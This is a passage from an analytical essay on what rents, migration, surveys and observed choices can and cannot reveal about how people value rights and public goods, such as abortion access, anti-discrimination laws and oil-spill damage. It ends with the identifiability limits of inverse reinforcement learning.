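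Malani's results for diabetes coverage conflict. Mandates appear to be worth $52 a month to renters, but they were associated with a $15,280 fall in home values. He offers all these numbers as a proof of concept, and they shouldn't be treated as more than that.

### Rents after the Dobbs ruling

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that states could ban abortion before a fetus is viable, which ended almost fifty years of federal protection. Thirteen states had near-total bans in force immediately or within a few months. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia kept abortion legal, and the rest had intermediate rules or bans that courts had blocked. The ruling let economists compare places with very different abortion laws before and after a known date.

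*The Market Value of Reproductive Rights* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2026) uses this change to estimate how abortion bans affected housing. The researchers summarize their approach for general readers in EconoFact's *Do State Abortion Bans Affect Housing Markets?* (2026). They use inflation-adjusted county rents and home values from Zillow, and vacancy rates from a Census Bureau survey of large metropolitan areas.

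The simplest approach would be difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison states from the change in the ban states. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bans. Synthetic difference-in-differences makes this assumption more plausible by giving more weight to comparison places whose earlier trends match those in the ban states.

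Suppose rents were rising by 4% a year in a ban state before the ruling, by 5% in comparison state A and by 1% in comparison state B. A blend of three parts A to one part B also rises by 4%. If A and B carry on as before and the ban state's rents rise by only 2% in the year after the ruling, the estimated effect is −2%. Using a plain average of A and B, which rises by 3%, would give an estimate of −1%.

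Formally, the method chooses the effect τ, along with μ, the α's and the β's, to minimize

Σ_i Σ_t (Y_it − μ − α_i − β_t − τ · W_it)² · ω_i · λ_t

Y_it is the rent in place i in period t, and W_it is 1 in ban places after the ruling and 0 otherwise. The overall average is μ, while α_i allows for places that are always more expensive or cheaper and β_t for changes that affect everyone. The weights ω_i give more weight to comparison places with matching trends, with a penalty that stops the method from relying on only a few of them. The weights λ_t give more weight to periods before the ruling when the comparison places looked most like they did after it, so a brief shock such as the start of the pandemic counts for less. The method calculates both sets of weights from the outcome data alone, so researchers have little room to choose a convenient comparison.

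On average, the bans lowered rents by 2.2% between July 2022 and June 2025, and by 4.0% in the last of those years. They raised rental vacancy rates by 1.1 percentage points on average and by 1.8 points in the last year, which is a large change for rates that typically range from 5% to 7%. The economists report that their findings hold after they account for changes in housing supply, since a building boom could also lower rents and leave flats empty.

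The estimates for home values have the same sign but are less precise. The economists describe them as similar in size in the paper's abstract and as smaller in their summary for EconoFact, where they note that renters can respond faster than owners. Another possible reason for a smaller effect, based on Malani's argument, is that a month's rent pays for living under this month's law, while a house price also depends on what buyers expect the law to be in later years. Wisconsin's ban lasted only until September 2023, and buyers elsewhere may have expected their state's ban to be temporary too.

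For a flat that would otherwise rent for $1,500 a month, 2.2% is $33 and 4.0% is $60. Under Albouy's US calibration, the same percentages amount to about 0.8% and 1.4% of income. These figures leave out wages. If employers in ban states also had to pay 1% more to attract staff, that would add roughly another 0.5% of income.

The estimates may also reflect more than access to abortion. Jason Lindo, one of the economists, told a news site that the effects could come partly from what a ban signals about how a state treats women (quoted in Lamb (2026), *Abortion Supporters Focus On Economics, Not Morality*). The estimates would also include the effects of any other change since 2022 that separated ban states from similar places elsewhere. More such changes will occur over a longer period, so the 4.0% estimate for the latest year is less secure than its size suggests.

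Lamb, who opposes abortion, also objects that the research had funding from the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for abortion access. Common Dreams reports that the economists adapted the paper from one they had prepared for the centre. The automatic weights limit how much a sponsor could influence the result, but the researchers still chose which states to compare.

### Who moved, and who stayed away

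If people dislike the bans, some should leave the ban states or avoid moving there. *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same economists, tested this using requests to the US Postal Service to forward mail. In the year after the ruling, ban states lost 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter because of the bans, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.9. Across the 13 states, that is about 128,700 people in a year. Leaving out any one state gave estimates between 3.5 and 4.9.

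People living alone or with non-relatives responded much more than families did. By the fourth quarter, the bans were causing states to lose 27 of these movers per 10,000 non-family households. For families, the average loss was about 6 per 10,000, with no clear growth. People in non-family households are often young, and young adults move more easily and are more likely to support access to abortion.

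A rough calculation suggests the migration and housing results are consistent. If the latest quarterly loss, 4.9 per 10,000 residents, continued until mid-2025, the ban states would have about 0.6% fewer residents than they otherwise would. About a third of American households rent, so if nearly all the missing residents would have been renters, their absence would empty 1.5% to 2% of rental homes, close to the 1.8-point rise in vacancies.

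The estimated population losses are tiny compared with what people say they would do. In a 2024 survey that Dench and colleagues cite, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they would probably or definitely not live in a state that banned abortion. The estimated loss in the first year was 0.17% of the population. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered only young adults and many of them already lived in states without bans. Even so, someone can sincerely prefer not to live under a ban and still stay in Texas for a job or to be near a parent.

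Molina, Siegal and Choi (2026), in *Migration Responses to State Abortion Policy*, studied earlier and milder laws that limited how late in pregnancy a woman could have an abortion. Only North Carolina had a 20-week limit in 2006, but 19 states had one by 2019. The economists modelled the number of people moving between each pair of states, controlling for economic conditions, politics and permanent features of the pair, such as distance. A 20-week limit reduced moves into a state by about 9% but had no detectable effect on moves out. This supports Malani's point about people who are moving anyway. They can easily avoid a state, while a resident who dislikes the new law has to give up a home to escape it.

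Men and women responded similarly, and the response was large among women aged 65 and over, who will never need an abortion themselves. Molina and colleagues conclude that some people want to live in a state whose laws match their beliefs. A fall in rents after a ban can therefore reflect both the value of access to people who might need an abortion and the value other people place on living under laws they agree with.

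### Whose valuation the rent measures

The 2.2% rent discount alone can't establish how much residents value abortion rights on average, because the marginal movers after Dobbs were probably not typical residents. Most American homes remained in places where abortion was legal. In Malani's model, if people could move freely, those who cared most would therefore have left the ban states, and the remaining discount would reflect people who cared much less. The 2.2% would then understate the average value of the right to those who want it. But the people who responded were disproportionately young and single, and so more likely than average to support access. Many residents of ban states support the bans, so the average valuation across all residents there could be lower than 2.2% or even negative.

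A law's supporters and opponents also have opposite effects on rents, which can cancel out. Suppose a ban makes 100,000 households want to leave a state and 80,000 others want to move in. Demand falls by only 20,000 homes, so rents may hardly change, and an economist could easily mistake this for indifference even if all 180,000 households feel strongly.

Something similar happened among employees when companies announced after the ruling that they would pay for staff to travel for abortions. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job website, reports that clicks on these companies' job postings rose by 8% relative to similar postings. But the study behind that figure, *We've Got You Covered* (Adrjan, Gudell and colleagues, 2023), found that existing employees became less satisfied with management, particularly in male-dominated jobs. The companies' advertised wages rose, most of all where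 satisfaction had fallen. Someone who looked only at wages might conclude that workers disliked the benefit, although it attracted some and annoyed others.

Wealth also affects the result, because a richer household with the same preference can bid more. Malani suggests weighting each household in inverse proportion to its income, but this corrects for wealth only partly if the law affects rich and poor differently.

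Other people can't express their preferences through rents at all. Malani names children, prisoners and members of the armed forces, none of whom can move to a state because they like its laws. A 16-year-old who disagrees with her parents about abortion, for example, can't rent a flat elsewhere. Adults who can't pay for a deposit and a van are in a similar position. Dench, Pineda-Torres and Myers (2024) estimate that the bans raised births by 2.3% in the first half of 2023. Many of those births were to women who would otherwise have had an abortion and who did not, or could not, travel to another state for one. The ban may have mattered more to some of them than to anyone who moved, but those who didn't move had little influence on the change in rents.

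The fall in rents doesn't compensate people in proportion to what they lose, either. Every tenant in a $1,500 flat saves the same $33 a month, including those who support the ban and those it will never affect. Landlords bear the cost, and taxpayers may pay as well. Lu and Ye (2024), in *Roe v. Rates*, found that interest rates on local government bonds rose in states with near-total bans, relative to states with laws protecting abortion.

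### Why a universal right has no price

The price of a right also depends on how many places offer it. Malani makes this argument with a demand curve, and the effect can be strong. Suppose a country has ten states with a million homes each, moving is free, and the states differ only in whether they offer a certain right. Six million households value the right at amounts spread evenly from $6,000 a year down to nothing, and the other four million don't care about it.

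If k states have the right, the k million households that value it most will live there. The marginal household is the last of these, so for k up to 6 the yearly rent premium is

6,000 − 1,000 · k

The total value to the residents is larger because every other household values the right more than the marginal household does. With three states, for example, valuations among the three million households range from $3,000 to $6,000 and average $4,500, for a total of $13.5 billion.

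| States with the right | Rent premium per home | Premium times homes | Value to residents | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5.0 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.91 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $9.0 billion | $13.5 billion | 0.67 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $5.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 0.29 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $18.0 billion | 0 |
| 10 | No state to compare | – | $18.0 billion | – |

Households' tastes are the same in every row. A household that would pay $5,900 for the right values it just as much when all ten states have it, but no longer has to outbid anyone to get it. Once at least six states have the right, everyone who wants it can have it without paying extra, and an economist comparing rents would conclude that it is worthless. When all ten have it, there are no states without it to compare them with. A machine learner has the same problem when some feature never varies in the training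 data.

The premium can even be negative. Suppose the other four million households dislike the right, and the amounts they would pay to avoid it are spread evenly from nothing to $4,000 a year. If eight states adopt it, two million of these households must live under it, and the one among them that dislikes it most will stay only if rents are $2,000 a year lower than in the other states. Judged by rents, the right looks like a nuisance, although three-quarters of the people who live under it are glad to have it.

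Malani's remedy is to estimate the premium separately for each number of adopting states and add up the results, which recovers the whole demand curve. When he did this for diabetes mandates, the rent premium started at $25.85 a month for the first average-sized state and fell by $1.10 with each further state, reaching zero after about 23. The method requires states to adopt the law one after another while tastes stay the same, but valuations can rise as a law spreads, for instance if people learn from experience that it works. It also can't be used when a court establishes a right for the whole country at once, because there is no series of prices to add up.

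For the same reason, rents can understate the value of rights that matter mainly to a minority. If 5% of households want protection against some form of discrimination, the rest don't care, and half of all homes are in places that offer it, the rent premium for those homes is zero, whether the protection is worth $500 or $50,000 a year to each household that wants it.

### The price gap for anti-discrimination laws

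A large price gap between places with and without a right is no more reliable as a measure of the right's value. Zillow's *LGBTQIA+ Home Shoppers Face a Costly Trade-Off for Legal Protections* compares American jurisdictions that explicitly ban housing discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity with those that don't. A typical home cost $435,884 in jurisdictions with these protections and $297,628 in those without, a gap of 46%. If this gap measured the value of the protections, the marginal buyer would be paying about $138,000 for them.

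Zillow thinks the laws are unlikely to raise home values. Hawaii and California had the protections, and homes there cost 180% and 148% more than in unprotected places, but these states also have beaches, mild winters and, in California's case, Silicon Valley. Iowa and Michigan had protections too, and their homes cost 30% and 22% less. If these gaps measured how much buyers value the protections, the same protections would have to raise prices in some states and lower them in others.

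To estimate the value of the protections, an economist would need to track prices in places that adopted them and in similar places that didn't, as Dench and colleagues did for abortion bans. Even then, the estimate would combine the preferences of gay and transgender buyers with those of everyone else. Malani considers it a serious flaw that his method gives weight to prejudice. If landlords and neighbours who want to discriminate avoid places that forbid it, they lower the measured value of the law. He advises caution in applying the method to laws that people support or oppose for reasons one would refuse to count.

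### Rights as a concern separate from welfare

Lamb objects that research on rents and migration distracts from the moral question, which for him is the humanity of the unborn, and that no calculation can take away a human being's value. A supporter of abortion rights could likewise object that a woman's authority over her own body doesn't depend on whether rents fall by 2.2% or 0.2%. On either view, a right limits what others may do to a person, however much they would pay to do it.

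Economists usually work within welfarism, which judges a policy only by its effects on people's utility. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024), in *Preferences for Rights*, tested whether ordinary people think this way. They recruited 1,800 participants online to make decisions about goods for low-income people in Memphis, Tennessee. People often describe two of these goods, lawyers and health care, as rights. Others, such as bus tickets and gym memberships, served as a neutral comparison.

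In one experiment, a lottery had given the good to one of two people in equal need. Neither knew the result, and participants could pay to stop the researchers from running the lottery again. A welfarist would pay nothing, because a second draw would still give the good to someone who needed it just as much, and nobody would know they had lost it. But 53% of participants paid when the good was a lawyer or health care, and 46% paid when it was a neutral good.

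In another experiment, on freedom of choice, participants could give someone cash or pay extra to let that person choose between the cash and a good. Among participants who were at least 90% sure the person would take the cash, 55% paid extra when the good was a lawyer or health care, and 39% did when it was a neutral good.

Of the participants who decided about lawyers or health care, 73% made at least one choice that welfarism can't explain. That figure probably overstates how many people care about rights as such. Nearly half paid to protect a lottery for things like bus tickets, which few people regard as a right, so some of the payments may reflect confusion or a dislike of reversing decisions. The choices about health care were also hypothetical. The gap between the two kinds of goods, about 8 percentage points for the lottery and 16 for freedom of choice, is better evidence of concern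 for rights. In a follow-up with 6,000 new participants, people paid more to protect the lottery when the lawyer would make a bigger difference, so the concern doesn't seem to be limited to trivial decisions.

Welfarists reply that if people care about rights for their own sake, that concern is part of their utility and should be counted. Caspi and colleagues prove a version of this. When people's own preferences include concern for rights, and differ enough from purely welfarist ones, a social welfare function that only adds up utilities can rank policies the same way as one that values rights directly. Their participants also paid to act on these concerns, so at least some people will trade a right against money.

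This answers the claim that economics has no room for rights, but it makes a right depend on how many people care about it and how strongly. A defender of rights will say that a prisoner should have a lawyer even if nobody else cares whether he gets one. Welfarists who count every preference must also count unattractive ones. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) studied people choosing what form of aid others should receive. They found that the choices mainly reflected motives other than the recipients' welfare, including a wish to restrict their autonomy.

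Even a welfarist who fully accepts the reply can't use rents to measure this concern. The participants in Memphis's lottery could pay to protect someone else's claim. But a woman in Dallas who thinks every woman should be able to have an abortion gains access only for herself by moving to Denver. The women who stay in Dallas still live under the ban, so she has no reason to pay higher rent for their sake.

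## Values that leave no trace in any market

Unlike the woman in Dallas, someone in Chicago who wants grizzly bears to survive in Montana, but never plans to go there, can't get even part of what she wants by moving, because no house or job comes with more surviving bears. Economists call the value she places on the bears nonuse value, meaning the value of something's existence to people who will never use or visit it. Legal documents often call it passive use value.

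### Krutilla's case for counting existence

Economists used to leave such feelings out of their calculations. The ecologist Aldo Leopold complained in the 1940s that bird lovers had to claim that insects would eat everyone up if songbirds disappeared, because only an economic argument counted. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how John Krutilla, an economist and keen outdoorsman, changed this. In 1958 Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared plans for dams in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, and treated the appeal of the wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. By 1967, in *Conservation Reconsidered*, Krutilla was arguing that such comparisons miss the loss to people who want the place left alone. He wrote that the "mere existence" of natural variety has value for them. By this reasoning, people's love of songbirds is itself an economic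 reason to protect them, whether or not the birds control insects.

Krutilla also pointed out that people can still dam a wild canyon later, but they can't restore one they have dammed. Keeping the choice open is worth something even to people who aren't sure they will ever care about the canyon.

His approach still counts only what humans feel. When someone asked the naturalist John Muir what rattlesnakes were good for, he answered that they were good for themselves. Existence value includes Muir's concern for the snakes but not any value the snakes have in themselves.

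Economists disagree about whether to count nonuse value. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, give the example of land that could become either a coal mine or an endangered-species sanctuary closed to visitors. Some economists would give the sanctuary a value of zero because nobody will use it. Others accept that it has value but would leave the decision to politicians or experts, since they doubt that anyone can express that value in money. Carson and colleagues think a careful survey can measure it in money.

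### Why purchases can't reveal existence value

Market behaviour can reveal the full value of some public goods, which everyone shares and nobody can buy more of alone. In 1974 the economist Karl-Göran Mäler set out the condition that makes this possible, called weak complementarity. It holds if a person who doesn't use a place doesn't care about its quality.

Suppose an angler makes (60 − p) / 10 trips to a lake each year when a trip costs p dollars. At the current price of $20 she makes four trips, and at $60 she would stop going. The area under her demand curve and above the price is ½ × 40 × 4, so the fishing is worth $80 a year to her beyond what she pays. After a cleanup, her demand rises to (80 − p) / 10, so she makes six trips and the area grows to ½ × 60 × 6, or $180. The cleanup is therefore worth $100 a year to her if weak complementarity holds, meaning that she would not care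 whether the lake was clean if the price were high enough to keep her away.

If she would also pay $50 a year to keep the lake clean even if she never visited it, the cleanup is worth $150 a year to her, and her trips reveal only two-thirds of that. If a neighbour doesn't fish but would also pay $50, trips reveal none of that value.

A simple utility function shows why. Let x be the money someone spends on ordinary goods, q the health of a distant wilderness, and b how much the person cares about it:

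U = ln x + b · q

Someone with an income of $50,000 will spend $50,000 whatever b is, since nothing on sale changes q. But the most she would pay to raise q by one unit is the sum C that leaves her as well off as before:

ln(50,000 − C) + b = ln 50,000, so C = 50,000 · (1 − exp(−b))

She would pay about $498 a year if b is 0.01 and nothing if b is zero. Her concern has no effect on what she buys, even if the model includes more ordinary goods, because b · q is the same whichever goods she picks. The function also violates weak complementarity, since she values q without using anything connected to it.

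People can have both kinds of value at once. Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2000), in *What's the Use?*, write utility as

U = T[u(x, q), q]

where x now stands for a whole list of purchases. The first q affects how people choose among goods, for example by making a fishing trip more attractive. The second q affects only how well off they are. Any function T that rises with u produces the same purchases, so purchase data can never show how much the second q matters. This is an exact case of partial identifiability. Economists can't escape it by assuming weak complementarity, because that too is a claim about T. Purchases can sometimes rule the assumption out, according to *A Revealed Preference Feasibility Condition for Weak Complementarity*, but they can never confirm it. Even estimates of ordinary use value depend on a restriction that nobody can test, as Herriges and colleagues note in the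 published version of *What's the Use?*.

Larson (1992) thinks, in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, that economists gave up on behaviour too quickly. People have limited time as well as limited money, and he doubts that a change in the wilderness has affected someone's welfare if it alters neither what she buys nor how she spends her day. Such a person wouldn't take the time to answer a survey about it either. He proposes replacing weak complementarity with other assumptions that allow nonuse value to be above zero. One is that when the price of fishing is high enough to stop all trips, a cleaner lake doesn't change demand for anything else, after adjusting income to keep the person equally well off. Under that assumption, economists can calculate nonuse value from ordinary demand curves.

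Larson is probably right that few people care about a wilderness without reading about it, watching a film about it or giving money to protect it. But these traces don't show how much they value it. A donor's $20 makes almost no difference to the bears, so someone who would vote for a $100 tax to save them may give nothing and hope that others will. Larson can also calculate a number only because the added assumption supplies the missing information, and a different assumption would produce a different number from the same fishing trips.

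### Why nobody works overtime to buy a wilderness

Being unable to buy a public good may also affect how much people earn. In *The Valuation of Public Goods*, Flores and Graves (2001) assume that people work to buy what they want. They imagine a woman who wants many market goods and works long hours to pay for them, and a strong environmentalist who wants few. If the environmentalist could buy cleaner air or the survival of species, he would work more to pay for them. Since he can't, he takes more time off and may invest less in his education.

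Their example uses the utility function

U = a · ln X + g · ln q + l · ln L

where X is market goods, q is the public good, L is free time, and the weights a, g and l add up to 1. Suppose that people have 80 hours a week to divide between work and free time. When they can buy only market goods, they work a share a / (a + l) of those hours. If they could also buy the public good, they would work a share a + g.

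| Weights on goods, public good, free time | Hours worked now | Hours if the public good were for sale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0, 0.55 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.45 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 0.80 |

If Sten has the weights in the second row and earns $25 an hour, he makes about $889 a week and spends it all on market goods. If he could buy the public good, he would earn $1,000 a week and spend $200 of it on that good. About $111 of the $200 would come from extra work and $89 from buying fewer market goods. Because he can't buy the public good, his income is 11% lower, and nothing he buys shows that he values the environment.

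Sten's working hours don't reveal how much he values the environment either. The hours in the table hardly differ between rows, and a man who cared nothing for the environment but had the same relative taste for goods and free time as Sten would work exactly as many hours. An economist who knows only their pay and purchases can't tell the two men apart.

Flores and Graves also prove that economists usually understate willingness to pay for an improvement if they treat income as fixed. Suppose the government doubles the public good. Sten would give up at most $141 a week for this if he could not change his hours. If he could, he would work about three hours more and give up up to $148. For a tenfold increase, the figures are $389 and $451. He would pay more with flexible hours because he could cut back on free time as well as shopping.

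The proof shows the direction of the error, but in this example the error is only 5% for a doubling and 14% for a tenfold increase. In the model it disappears for very small improvements. Flores and Graves think the undervaluation is substantial in practice. They suggest that American incomes might be 10% higher if people could buy environmental quality the way they buy other goods. If all of that extra $1,000 billion went to the environment, spending on it would rise from $400 billion to $1,400 billion. They present this as a rough guess and have no data on how much more people would work.

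### Asking people after two oil spills

If behaviour can't reveal nonuse value, researchers can ask people about it in a contingent valuation survey. The survey describes a public good and a way of paying for it, and respondents say what they would pay or whether they would vote for it at a given price. Real referendums can also reveal nonuse value, as Carson and colleagues point out, but governments rarely hold one on a single wilderness.

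The method became the subject of a legal fight after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Few Americans had visited that coast, so most of the public's loss was nonuse value. Researchers working for the State of Alaska described a programme to prevent another such spill and asked a national sample whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by a stated amount. The median household would pay about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationwide. Larson mentions that estimates this large alarmed businesses, which could face damages based on them.

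After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required the government to write rules for assessing the damage from spills. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether those assessments could rely on surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that surveys could give courts a reliable enough starting point if they met strict conditions. Interviewers should preferably question people face to face and ask them to vote for or against a specific programme at a stated cost. They should describe the programme accurately, and remind people that paying for it would leave them less money for other things and that other, undamaged places exist. They should ask what people would pay to prevent the harm rather than what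 they would accept in compensation, because the first figure is usually lower. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* describes how the panel also put the burden of proof on researchers for some requirements, such as showing that people would pay more to prevent greater damage.

In 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig caused a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (Bishop, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports on the survey that NOAA commissioned for the damage assessment. Interviewers described the harm and a programme to prevent a similar spill, then asked people whether they would vote for the programme if it meant paying a one-time tax of a given amount. One group heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation. Another group heard about these and about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals,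 young fish and young sea turtles. Bishop and colleagues judge that respondents found the programme plausible and based their votes on the harm and the cost.

World Oil's *BP Gulf oil spill damage valued at $17.2 billion in new study* reports that the average household in the second group would pay $153. Multiplying by about 112 million households gives the $17.2 billion in the title. An error of $10 in the household average would change the total by more than $1 billion. Some critics object to the multiplication itself, but Carson and colleagues reply that it follows from the definition of a public good. One household's enjoyment of a clean coast doesn't reduce what is left for others, so the coast's value to society is the sum of its values to all households.

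### Do people mean what they say?

The most obvious objection is that nobody pays the tax. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* argues that respondents have little reason to think hard when a wrong answer has no consequences for them, and that experiments suggest surveys greatly overestimate what people would really pay. Carson and colleagues reply that respondents need to believe that the survey will influence a real decision and that they could end up paying. They also doubt that people choose more carefully in shops. Most surveys ask about sums between $5 and $250 and take 20 to 40 minutes to explain the good, which is longer than many people spend choosing a novel or a restaurant at a similar price.

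Respondents might also say yes to please the interviewer. Carson and colleagues describe a test of this with the *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire. Half the respondents wrote down their answer, sealed it in an envelope and put it in a locked box. They were willing to pay about as much as those who answered aloud. This is good evidence against one source of bias, but both groups knew they wouldn't be billed. The call-centre applicants who chose between jobs had a stronger reason to be honest, because they were applying for real work.

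Another objection is that people don't seem to respond enough to the size of the good. In a 1993 study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds a year from dying in ponds of waste oil. The averages were $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and 0.04 cents in the last. Defenders of surveys reply that the questionnaire also described each loss as about 2% of the bird population or less, so respondents may reasonably have seen little difference between them.

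The *Deepwater Horizon* survey did better. Households told about the shorter list of injuries would pay $136, and those told about the longer list, which added dolphins, corals, fish and turtles, would pay $17 more. People therefore took some notice of what they were buying. It is harder to judge whether the increase is large enough, since no theory specifies how much more the longer list should be worth. People may add little for each further species because they care about the Gulf as a whole, or because they are mainly expressing dismay at oil companies.

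Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that respondents are offering to pay for moral satisfaction, or a "warm glow", and not for the good itself. Carson and colleagues answer that economists don't normally ask why people want things, and that a benefit counts whatever its source. That is a fair reason to count the feeling, but it doesn't make the amount they state a good guide to policy. If people would pay $80 for the feeling of helping birds, and would get the same feeling from saving 2,000 or 200,000, their answers can't help a government choose between a small rescue programme and a large one.

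### Paying to gain and being paid to lose

The answer also depends heavily on whether economists ask what people would pay to have a clean coast or what they would accept as compensation for losing it. Graves (2009), in *The Simple Analytics of the WTA-WTP Disparity for Public Goods*, cites John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell's review of 45 studies, which found that people typically demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The gap was smallest for money and ordinary goods and largest for public goods, where Graves puts the ratio at perhaps ten or twenty to one. The ratio was as high or higher when people dealt in real money, so hypothetical questions don't explain the gap.

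The gap between what people would pay to prevent a loss and what they would demand to accept it can decide whether a project goes ahead. A $50 billion programme to prevent another Gulf spill would fail a test based on the $17.2 billion that households would pay. It would pass a test based on the compensation they would demand, even if that were only three times as much. If the public already has a right to a clean coast, compensation seems the more appropriate measure. American practice uses willingness to pay because it is more cautious. Flores and Graves think this leads governments to provide too little environmental protection.

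Part of the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to lose it is consistent with ordinary economics. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be large when a good has no close substitute. A person's wealth limits what she can pay to save the last wild grizzlies, but no sum might make up for losing them. Other explanations are psychological. Kahneman and others argue that people dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Feeling responsible matters too. In one experiment, people wanted much more money for a Norfolk pine seedling if they believed the buyer would destroy it.

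Graves argues that measured willingness to pay will be too low if people have never earned the income they would have spent on public goods, and he proposes treating the compensation figure as closer to the truth. In Sten's case, though, this effect is small. With fixed hours, he would pay $141 a week for a doubling of the public good and would want $168 to go without it, a ratio of about 1.2. With flexible hours, the figures are $148 and $160, a ratio of about 1.1. Something else must account for most of a ratio of ten. The psychological explanations also make it unclear which figure to use, because they suggest that people don't have a single value for the coast that a better survey could uncover.

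### Combining house purchases with survey answers

For goods that people do live near, researchers can compare survey answers with what people paid. *Economic benefits of remediating the Buffalo River, New York area of concern* (Braden, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for a river with contaminated sediment. South of the river, proximity to it lowered house prices by a total of $118 million, or 5.4% of their value. Recent home buyers' survey answers implied that a full cleanup would be worth about $250 million in the same area. Measured against the survey, prices reflected 47% of the cleanup's value. Braden and colleagues left the reason for the gap to later research.

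The same team used a nearly identical survey on the Sheboygan River in Wisconsin. *Multi-Site Economic Benefits of Sediment Remediation at Great Lakes Areas of Concern* (Braden, 2008) reports that 850 recent buyers received it by post and 370 completed it. They chose between homes that differed in size, price, distance from the river and water condition. The final paper, *Economic Benefits of Remediating the Sheboygan River Wisconsin Area of Concern* (2008), puts the loss in house prices at $158 million and the survey value at $218 million, for a recovered share of 0.72. But the evidence is strong for only $49 million of the price loss, which alone would make the share 0.22. Changes in the analysis had raised both figures since an earlier draft, which put the price loss at $109 million and the median survey value at $184 million.

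Phaneuf, Taylor and Braden (2013), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Data to Estimate Preferences for Residential Amenities*, returned to Buffalo and estimated a single set of preferences from both sources. In a simple version, choices in the survey follow a utility function in which a home loses c units for each extra $1,000 in price and gains a units for each step away from the contamination, so one more step is worth a / c thousand dollars. A hedonic model of house sales gives a second estimate of the same quantity, which we can call m. If people have the same tastes when they buy homes and when they answer surveys, then on average

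m − a / c = 0

Phaneuf and colleagues add this condition to the ones that make the utility function fit the survey choices. They then use the generalized method of moments, which finds the coefficients that come closest to meeting all the conditions together. Matching the ratio a / c, rather than a and c separately, works even if people choose more randomly in a survey than in a real purchase, because that would shrink both coefficients by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

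Each source makes up for a weakness in the other. The survey, like the choice experiments on jobs, can vary each feature independently. It can also offer buyers a fully clean river, which nobody in Buffalo could choose at the time. The sales show what people did with a large amount of their own money. Phaneuf and colleagues report evidence supporting the combined estimates.

When the sources disagree, combining them can't show which is right. Suppose the survey implies that a step away from the contamination is worth $15,000 and house prices imply $9,000. The $9,000 is too low if buyers don't know what is in the sediment or if moving costs keep the price gap small, and the $15,000 is too high if respondents overstated what they would pay because they would never have to pay it. The combined estimate will normally fall between the two, nearer to the more precise source, even if that source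 is also the more biased one.

*Residential Mobility and the Value of Water Quality Improvements* provides a further check by comparing neighbourhoods near Milwaukee's polluted estuary before and after an actual cleanup. Most earlier research had relied on hypothetical cleanups or on differences between places at one time. The comparison can show how neighbours respond to cleaner water, but it can't measure the value to someone in Arizona who will never see the Great Lakes but would like their rivers to be clean. A survey could include her, but researchers would have no house purchase near Buffalo or Milwaukee to check her answer against.

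## What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover

Economists can use questionnaires to ask people what they value, but an inverse reinforcement learning program usually has only a record of what people did. It can miss a value because it assumes the wrong model of how people choose, or because the value never affected any choice. Privacy on messaging apps can illustrate both problems.

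Suppose the users of a messaging app can move to a rival that is identical except that it keeps their messages private. Privacy is worth 2 to each of them, in the units of the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1. Moving costs them 1.5, because they have to persuade their friends to follow. The share who move is

1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1.5))) ≈ 0.62

A learner that accounts for privacy but not for the cost of moving will estimate the value of privacy at 0.5, because at that value 62% of people would choose it. This estimate is a quarter of the true value. More data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 users, and from 0.46 to 0.54 with 10,000.

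Now suppose a law makes every messaging app private. Like a universal right, privacy then has no effect on which app people choose. If there are two apps and they are otherwise alike, half the users will choose each one, whether privacy is worth 0, 2 or 200 to them. A careful learner that began by treating every value from 0 to 4 as equally likely would be correct to still do so after a million choices.

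### What a perfectly observed policy leaves open

Choices made over time are harder to interpret, because each one affects what people get now and the situation they face next. Here s is a person's current situation, or state, a is the action they take, and s′ is the state that follows. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a unit of reward in the next period is worth now.

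Even a learner that knows the policy, the discount factor and the effects of every action can't pin down the reward function r. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The altered reward function

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

produces exactly the same behaviour as r, where E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving this for the economists' model in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the machine-learning version.

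The proof is short. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, counting everything the person can expect from then on, so that an action is worth r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log of an action's probability is this value minus V(s). Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

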